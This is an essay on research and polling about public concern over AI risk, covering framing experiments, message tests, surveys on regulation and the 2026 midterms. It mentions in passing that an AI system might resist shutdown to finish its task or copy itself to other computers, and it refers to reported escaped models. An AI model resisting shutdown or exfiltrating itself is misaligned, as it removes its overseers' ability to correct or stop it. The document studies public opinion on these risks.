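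Two LEAP comparisons between experts and the public bear on fear of AI. The public put the chance of an AI disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion at 35 percent, while the experts put it at 62 percent. Yet the experts were more optimistic about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In the eighth wave, 58 percent of experts and 70 percent of superforecasters expected that effect to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public.

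O'Donovan and colleagues reused questions from a 2023 British government survey and found that 9 percent of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year after the public, so small differences between the groups mean little. But the gap over benefits was too large to dismiss, since more than a third of the public did not think AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the researchers.

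Experts and forecasters differ from the public most clearly in how much change they expect from AI. In LEAP's eighth wave, experts and superforecasters gave AI a larger place in history than the public did. Over the previous nine months, they had raised their estimates, while the public's had barely moved. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues that found a similar pattern, with 41 percent of 2,352 AI scientists seeing both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public.

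## How descriptions of AI risk change people's concern

Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to emphasize. Someone warning the public about AI might describe human extinction or a chatbot that gives a teenager terrible advice, and both warnings may be true. President Trump's renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence" was also an attempt at framing, though a promotional one. A frame may change how much people worry, what they worry about, or neither. Researchers can test this by giving different descriptions to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers.

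### Five common frames

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a complete example of the extinction frame. It makes clear how severe the outcome would be and that nobody would escape it, but not how this would happen or what readers could do about it.

People who campaign about present harms usually start with a victim. In August 2025, many news outlets covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Parents can easily imagine such a case, and it directs attention to a particular product and the company that sells it, and away from dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet. The remedy may also be narrow, since an age limit for chatbots wouldn't stop an agent from copying itself to other computers.

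In *The Terminator* and many similar films, hateful machines with bodies rebel against the people who made them. The usual argument about loss of control requires neither hatred nor a body, because a system might resist a shutdown simply to finish its task. These films also leave out people misusing AI. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars complained that popular stories about AI go to extremes. In some, machines take over or threaten people's livelihoods, and in others they solve all the world's problems.

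In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz framed AI development as a race between nations when he said that the United States would beat China through faster innovation, not European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the remark and argues that talk of an arms race limits regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. The race frame emphasises the disadvantages of coming second and leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of what it has built, or that the two countries agree on limits.

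The last frame presents AI as an ordinary technology that needs ordinary rules. For example, a health regulator might put a program that reads X-rays through the same kind of trial as a new scanner. This frame draws attention to methods governments already know, such as testing products and making sellers liable for damage. But regulators often learn from accidents, and they might not be able to correct their mistakes after a severe loss of control. The scholars in Chubb and colleagues' study wanted more everyday stories about AI, about things like cleaning or caring for old people. They thought such stories were rare because they attract less attention and advertising money.

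Most people seem comfortable with several frames at once. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that asked about human survival, 91 percent also said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, which frames the issue as one of ordinary rules. Framing AI as a race with China appears less powerful than politicians assume. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when told it might mean giving up the lead to China. But the race frame has some effect, because most respondents to the September CBS News poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, although they also wanted development to slow down.

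### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk from AI lowers concern about its present harms. A version of it was already common among the scholars interviewed in 2020. After ChatGPT's release, it became a standard criticism of framing AI as an extinction risk, and in June 2023 Nature ran an editorial urging people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks.

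Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people from the online panel Prolific. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that they could not secretly pick the most favorable ones afterwards.

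In a study by Hoes and Gilardi, some participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short introductory text. Others read five about immediate dangers or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first experiment, they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. The researchers later realised that this question mixed up different things, so in the second experiment they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether an outcome would occur within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). The third experiment used all three measures.

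The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings. The effect (β) is the difference from the control group in points on the scale.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
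| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so three or four tests would be expected to fall below 0.05 by luck even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore adjusted the p-values upwards.

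The extinction headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, the same change as if 28 of every 100 people had moved up one point and the rest had not moved.

If the distraction hypothesis were right, the seven results for immediate harm should be negative. Six are positive, although only one of those is clearly distinguishable from chance. Whichever headlines they saw, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

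In the second experiment, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower after reading headlines about extinction. This was the largest change on any of the ten-point scales, though its adjusted p-value was 0.001 above the usual threshold for significance. The headlines also seemed to make participants think immediate harms were more likely, but that result is much less certain. Perhaps the headlines mildly distracted some readers, who came to see biased software as common but trivial compared with human extinction.

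The third experiment did not replicate the result. The effect on perceived impact was slightly positive, and the average across the two experiments is a fall of about 0.16 points, which could be due to chance. The third experiment included no Britons, and its participants rated every statement in a category, whereas earlier participants had rated only one. Either change could have affected the result. The impact scale is also hard to interpret, because participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones. Few people can believe that human extinction would matter no more than misinformation, so participants may have used the scale to show how seriously they took each statement.

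On balance, the experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals much less concerned about present harms. They can't show what happens to the attention of legislators or the press, which is what many critics care about. A committee that spends its only hearing of the month on superintelligence can't spend it on hiring software, and newspapers have limited space on their front pages, so present harms could get less attention even if nobody's survey ratings changed. To detect this, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and articles over several years. Reading five headlines once is also very different from reading months of news, and even the control group had presumably seen plenty of AI headlines before the experiment.

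### Content matters more than wording

Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues asked Americans on Prolific for their views on AI before and after they read excerpts from three articles (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). One set of excerpts, labelled "Doomsday", described catastrophic risks and compared AI's coming power to that of nuclear weapons. The researchers kept the answers of the 97 readers who passed a comprehension test.

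These readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society afterwards, and the evidence for this change was overwhelming. They were also less confident that testing can make AI safe. But it was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, and their views on whether it would replace human workers barely changed. An alarming text about one danger may therefore affect people's general opinion of AI more reliably than their beliefs about that danger.

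The researchers used different statements about loss of control before and after the reading, which makes a real change harder to detect. They also changed the questions about safety testing, which may explain part of that result. The finding on society is firmer because they measured it with a single question and asked the same question both times.

The study's main purpose was to test the common complaint that writing about what AI "thinks" or "decides" gives readers a false picture of it, perhaps one closer to the films. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like terms. The two versions had almost the same effect on nearly every question. Small effects could still build up over years of reading. But in one session, the readers of the "Doomsday" excerpts changed their views because of what the articles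 described.

### Which messages would make people act

Campaigners want people to worry about AI, sign petitions and contact their representatives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would achieve this. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online in October 2025 and published the results in November. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which aims to mobilise the public over the risks of AI.

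The survey compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act. They did this 15 times, so each person saw a typical message three or four times (15 × 4/18 ≈ 3.3), alongside different sets of other messages. A message scores above zero if people choose it as the best more often than as the worst. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), prevents respondents from simply agreeing with everything.

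Of the six themes, jobs had the highest average score, followed by children. Existential risk had the lowest, and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, among whom it ranked fourth.

MaxDiff measures only relative strength, so the ranking doesn't show whether all six themes would move people to protest or none would. It also relies on what respondents said would make them act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The winning theme might therefore produce fewer petitions than its score suggests.

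Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor result of existential risk:

1. People avoid reminders of their own death. They may dismiss a message that everyone will die because it makes them anxious.
2. People underestimate exponential growth. A story in which AI improves itself faster and faster sounds unrealistic to them, so they see no urgency.
3. People engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. Most have had a job or know a child, but nobody has lived through a takeover by machines.

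The researchers took these explanations from work on other subjects and acknowledge having no experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI. Their results best fit the third explanation. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but that theme did better than existential risk, perhaps because people know what such weapons are. Children were one of the strongest themes, and the focus groups often brought up teenagers' suicides when discussing them.

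*The As-If Machine* (2026) also gives the third explanation some support. Participants worked with an AI system to write stories about how a bad future would affect them personally, which made distant policy risks feel closer. Each experiment compared these stories with only one standard text. The researchers also warn that a personal story can leave the political causes of a problem abstract, which would be a drawback for a campaign for new laws.

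Trippenbach and colleagues are open about their interest in the outcome. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they hope that pressure over jobs and children will lead to safety tests and independent audits that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They had no obvious reason to make extinction look weak, since it was their original concern. But their earlier research had already pointed to jobs and children as promising themes, and they describe the message test as validating that research. The choice of messages also matters a lot because each theme has only three. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the mental health theme's overall result.

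### Do the polls of September 2026 change the picture?

Eleven months after the Seismic test, 73 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. In the Politico poll, according to The Blaze, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted it to continue. These results don't necessarily show that extinction has become an effective message.

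YouGov's figure for concern about existential risk rose by nine points between the end of 2024 and April 2026, which makes Trippenbach and colleagues' 2025 claim that there was no strong evidence of growing concern look dated. So many people express concern that it is also hard to maintain that most refuse to think about the subject.

But none of the September pollsters asked people to choose between a message about extinction and one about jobs. A warehouse worker may be very concerned about both and sign only the petition about jobs. Answering a pollster also takes less effort than writing to a senator. In Quinnipiac's poll, more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, which fits the Seismic ranking, where weapons of mass destruction scored above existential risk. Only a repeat of the message test could show whether the ranking has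 changed. A repeat would be worthwhile because the summer's incidents gave people the kind of concrete example that was missing in 2025.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports Kestin and Soares's surveys of the audience before and after the event, so one of the study's two authors was also the speaker.

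About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power rose from 50 to 70 percent. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

The median jumped from 50 to 70 percent because of the answer format. People chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range, so the median could only stay at 50 percent or move to another midpoint. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 did not change their answer. The share who put the risk at 40 percent or more rose from 57 to 65 percent. The event probably moved opinion, but by less than the change in the median suggests.

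This audience was atypical, since its members had chosen to come and nearly half said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or were experts in it. Even before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The same statement drew agreement from 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The question about probability also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out one of the main reasons for giving a low probability.

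The event affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one, with an average rise of 12 points. The average change was 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher answer, and two gave a lower one.

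The groups started with similar estimates, so the experts' answers had room to rise. The simplest explanation is that the experts already knew the arguments and had taken them into account long ago. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have been better at judging the counterarguments, such as the idea that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would. Only two people changed their answers, so the downward movement needs little explanation.

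Part of the difference between newcomers and experts may come from the survey's design, because people reported their prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might well have concluded that they hadn't known much before. This would put people who changed their minds in the "newcomer" group and make the pattern look stronger than it was. Some may also have raised their estimates because they felt the occasion called for it, even though the survey was anonymous. Without a comparison group that attended a different talk, it is impossible to tell how much this mattered.

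### Who delivers the warning

Most people are more likely to hear about the danger of superintelligence from a company executive on the news than in a lecture. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research company Engagious, gives some evidence on how people respond to such messengers. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious held two rounds with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women.

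In the first round, in late July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. AI executives may not persuade much of the public, since 74 percent of Americans in a September Quinnipiac University poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

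For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives with a plain account of the OpenAI incident disclosed in July, in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was broken into. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them, so the incident appears to have persuaded people when the executives had not.

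These were focus groups, however, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or name a sponsor. Other parts of the script had also changed. The new version admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make an AI takeover seem like a matter for superheroes. In Engagious's groups, the films seem to have helped people understand a real event, or at least not to have stopped them from taking it seriously.

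Engagious recommends talking about present problems first, then recent incidents, and only then future catastrophes. This order combines several frames, and the dial tests gave no sign that people have to give up one worry to take on another. Participants in the first round supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself, but most of them still favoured a binding international agreement, so the race frame doesn't always lead people to oppose rules.

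Campaigners have also turned to popular online presenters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. The view count does not measure whether the episode made viewers more worried about AI.

### How long the effect lasts

The people in these experiments answered the final questions soon after reading or listening, and none of the researchers followed up months later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a large study of persuasion on other subjects, suggests that much of the effect would have faded by then. Participants discussed an issue in writing with either an AI system or a skilled human persuader. The humans changed attitudes by 7.3 percentage points on average, and the AI by 12.9. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten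 months later, the humans' effect had fallen to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the AI's to 1.9.

If the Harvard audience's average shift of about six points faded at the same rate as the human persuaders' effect, roughly a third of a point would remain by the following winter. This is only an illustration, because a talk on human extinction may be more memorable than a written conversation about an ordinary political issue, and some of the audience may have read the book afterwards.

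A single message is also a poor model of how people hear about AI. Between July and September 2026, Americans heard about escaped models, then a well-publicised resignation, then more warnings from people inside the industry. Each new story could renew people's worry before it had faded. In YouGov's polling, concern about extinction fell after the warnings of 2023 and rose again from 2025, which is compatible with this, although many other things changed in those years. To measure the effect of repeated warnings, researchers would need to send them to the same people for several months, keep a comparison group, and ask both groups the same questions long after the last message.

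## From worry to political demand

Salience is how high a person ranks an issue among the most important problems. It matters in politics because voters choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues. Suppose 80,000 of a district's 100,000 voters want strict rules for AI, but only 1% of them would change their vote over it. A candidate who opposes the rules could lose 800 votes. Suppose also that 10,000 voters want to keep a local hospital open, and half of them would change their vote over it. A candidate who lets it close could lose 5,000 votes, and so has more reason to worry about this smaller group.

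### A quarter of voters

Voters can worry about AI without considering it a top political issue. In The Argument's mid-2026 poll of registered voters, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 percent who did both.

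That means about 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two (2/27), compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4/73). Rounding makes these figures rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to how high voters ranked it. If the two answers were unrelated, about 1.6 percent of voters would have given both (27 percent of 6 percent), close to the 2 percent who did.

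Jain's title says that these voters don't care, which goes too far. They could choose only two issues, so a third worry would not be recorded, and someone who fears that AI will take their job may have chosen the economy.

Still, AI ranks low on longer lists too. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, a September report by Boudreau (2026) for the polling project Navigator Research, respondents could name several priorities for the president and Congress. Sixteen percent named AI, up from 7 percent the previous December, while 60 percent named inflation and the cost of living. In the spring, the pollsters at Blue Rose found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, according to Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*. But it had risen more than any other issue in a year and had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion.

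Few people mention AI when they answer in their own words. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026), from the week after The Argument's poll, asked for the most important political issue. The economy came first with 32 percent. AI did not get its own category, although climate change did with 1 percent.

Even so, 77 percent of 1,002 registered voters said in mid-May that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Voters can call an issue urgent without ranking it above others.

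### Why AI ranks so low

People may give alarming answers because doing so has no consequences for them. David Byler, a pollster quoted by Rowland in *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, points out that most people don't work in AI and so lose nothing if the government regulates it. Even slight worry is then enough reason to support regulation. Calling extinction likely also commits a respondent to nothing. The two answers were barely linked in The Argument's poll, which fits this explanation well, since a firm belief that everyone is likely to die ought to affect a person's priorities.

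Extinction may also seem too far off to matter at the next election. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, far fewer Americans thought it at least moderately likely within ten years than within 50. Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI had already affected most.

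Distance in time can't be the full explanation, because many people expect very powerful AI soon. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 percent of American adults expected superhuman AI within five years. They may still see a catastrophe as remote.

Blue Rose found AI's salience rising quickly in the spring, before any company disclosed an escaped model. By the time AI's salience had doubled in Navigator's polls, the public was also arguing about jobs and data centres, so the doubling doesn't prove that the summer's escapes made the danger feel real to people.

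Powerlessness is harder to test. The Los Angeles Times reported in October that Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when a reporter asked about AI and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, heard from voters who were angry less about any one use of AI than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control. About half the respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, but very few wanted that. People who feel powerless might well focus on problems they think a politician can fix. A pollster could test this by asking people whether they believe their vote has any effect on AI and comparing their answers with how high they rank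 AI as an issue.

There is better evidence that voters don't see either party as the one to trust on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in March 2026, 20 percent thought Republicans were better at handling AI, 19 percent chose Democrats, 33 percent said neither was doing a good job and 24 percent said they were about the same, according to Newsmax's *Voters Uneasy on AI, Distrust Both Parties* (2026). In October, about four in ten adults told AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, that they trusted neither party on AI. Only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it.

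The wording of a poll question can hide this. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, based on an April poll, reports that 51 percent preferred the Democrats on AI and 46 percent the Republicans. Hardly anyone seems undecided in that poll, compared with more than half in the NBC poll a few weeks earlier, presumably because Fox didn't offer "neither" as an answer.

The lack of a choice between parties helps explain why worry about AI changes few votes, since someone who thinks both parties are equally bad on AI has no reason to switch. It is a weaker explanation for AI's low ranking, because that person could still name AI as the country's biggest problem. AI probably ranks low more because people put the cost of living first, which they notice every time they buy groceries.

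### What people want done

Low salience doesn't mean that people have no preferences. Most Americans want AI companies to go more slowly and the government to set rules.

| Poll | Sample | What people were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 1,202 adults, by telephone | Four options for what American AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
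| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| Politico, in The Blaze, September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% pause; 31% continue; 22% don't know |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults, by text message and online panel | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |

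In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 23 percent chose one of the two remaining options or had no opinion. Reuters and Ipsos found the same month that 55 percent of Americans thought slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing, so about a third gave neither answer. The wish to slow down also predates the year's incidents. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 survey of 1,001 Americans, released by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72 percent wanted slower development and 8 percent wanted it faster.

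Support for a halt is much less certain. It was 30 percent in the Quinnipiac poll and 48 percent in Politico's, while 64 percent in the Future of Life Institute's survey wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Quinnipiac offered "slow down" as an alternative, and nearly half chose it. Politico offered only "pause" and "continue", so people who wanted something in between had to pick one or say they didn't know. CBS News also let respondents choose to slow AI without stopping it, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

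The Future of Life Institute has an interest in finding high public support. It published this survey three days before launching its 2025 statement against superintelligence, and the survey's most popular answer is close to the statement's demand. That answer is also hard to reject, because refusing to wait for proof of safety sounds like wanting to build something dangerous. Respondents first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, which many would have needed, but the Institute is a campaigning organisation and chose what those descriptions emphasised.

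The fieldwork looks ordinary. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the firm that ran the survey, says that respondents were randomly selected and the results weighted to match the population. The institute's general finding agrees with that of pollsters who have no stake in the issue, but its figures for a pause and for waiting until superhuman AI is proven safe are best read as upper estimates.

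About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to the environment and economic growth. The poll therefore shows that almost nobody objects to human control, but it doesn't show that people would put it first.

Support for particular rules is also broad. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that 80 percent favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce regulations, including 79 percent of Republicans. In the program's surveys of competitive states and districts, large majorities of both parties also favoured an international treaty regulating large-scale AI. In Fox News's May poll, voters split 51 to 49 between coordinating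 with other countries and having the United States act independently. Support for a treaty seems to weaken when people have to weigh it against their country's freedom to act alone.

### When a question names a cost

Support for restrictions on AI barely changes when a poll question mentions slower development, the drawback pollsters cite most often. It would be expected to fall if people favoured restrictions only when no drawback was mentioned. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and only 9 percent were opposed. A year earlier, Gallup had found 80 percent in favour of keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

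This is a weak test, though, because 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast. They see slower development as a benefit, so they aren't giving anything up by accepting it in exchange for safety.

Losing ground to China is more clearly a drawback. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten registered voters favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks, and two in ten favored advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Fox News mentioned the race in its question but didn't tell voters that being careful would mean losing it. In April, Change Research put that possibility to voters directly, and a majority still chose regulation.

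Other answers suggest that people care about the race with China, but not above everything else. AP-NORC found that slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China over AI, far below the share who said this about human control. Yet most of CBS News's respondents wanted both slower AI development and faster progress than China's. Both are possible if China slows down too, or if American companies are far enough ahead to slow down without losing their lead. Many respondents may not have thought about how to combine the two.

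Pollsters have said much less about the benefits people might have to give up. CBS News found Americans optimistic about AI's contribution to science, and some people cited hopes for medical advances as a reason not to stop it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, solving major scientific and social problems was also among the top reasons to develop advanced AI. Someone whose mother has Alzheimer's disease might support a pause in general but oppose one that delayed a treatment by five years. These surveys don't show how many people would change their minds in this way.

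A proper test would split one sample at random and show both halves the same proposal, mentioning the drawback to only one half. Comparing different polls can't isolate the effect of mentioning it, because their samples and dates also differ. The existing results do rule out the simplest version of the idea that people support regulation because it is easy to say yes in a poll, since support doesn't collapse as soon as a drawback is mentioned. They don't show what would happen if the drawback were personal, such as higher taxes or losing access to a favourite chatbot.

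### The midterm elections

Just over a month before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, nearly three quarters of voters told Quinnipiac that they were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). A Republican can truthfully give that answer and still vote Republican because of immigration, even if the Democrat has the stricter AI policy.

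Polls taken around election day gave very different impressions of how much AI mattered. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that AI came last, at 1 percent, when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes. In CNN's exit poll, 39 percent named the economy as their top concern and 32 percent named democracy. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters — but Democrats aren't popular either* (2026) lists four other issues, and the six shares add up to 100 percent, so either AI was not on the list or practically nobody picked it.

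Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres, which house the computers that run AI, were a major factor for more than half of voters. CBS let people call several things a major factor. About nine in ten voters said the same of government corruption, and about as many said it of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). CNN and Cygnal made people choose, and on those stricter measures worry about AI decided very few votes.

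Democrats won decisively, and several of the winners had campaigned against data centres or the AI industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) calls the result a warning to politicians who side with that industry. But it was a good year for Democrats in general, with President Trump's approval at 38 percent in the exit polls and most voters unhappy about the economy. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

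The clearest effect was in local votes on data centres. Mills counts 41 measures, and opponents of development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Salience matters much less in these votes because people are deciding a single question and don't have to give up anything else they want from a candidate.

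Polls suggest that people oppose data centres mainly because of concerns about electricity and water, so these 40 results should not be read as votes against superintelligence. In Navigator's September survey, Americans' main concerns about data centres were energy use and utility bills (44 percent) and scarce water (38 percent). In March, 72 percent of opponents cited electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as separate channels of hostility to AI. Annenberg's panel data support this distinction, since panel members turned against nearby data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country.

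Opposition to data centres is partly linked to views of AI. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called the buildings soulless and complained that nobody works there, and some wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. Cygnal's chief executive did not report extinction among their grievances. A data centre may be the only part of the AI industry that a town can vote on, so people with any grievance against AI have reason to oppose one.

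Jobs came up far more often. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo that they feared for careers they had just begun. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters* reports a survey of 2,511 working-class voters in which 73 percent were concerned that AI would cause job losses. The survey was commissioned by Working Families Power, a campaign group that wants candidates to take up the issue, but the result is in line with the October Ipsos poll, in which about twice as many people saw a high risk of job losses as saw a high risk of extinction.

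Fear of losing control influenced campaign spending more than it influenced voting, because some donors held that fear themselves. Public First, an American political group and not the London pollster that ran the survey for Politico, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation. Its backers include Anthropic and Dario Amodei. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million to support light federal regulation.

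Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it supported many candidates in safe seats. The most expensive direct contest between the two groups was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Many things affect a primary, but this race is hardly evidence that a record on AI safety wins elections.

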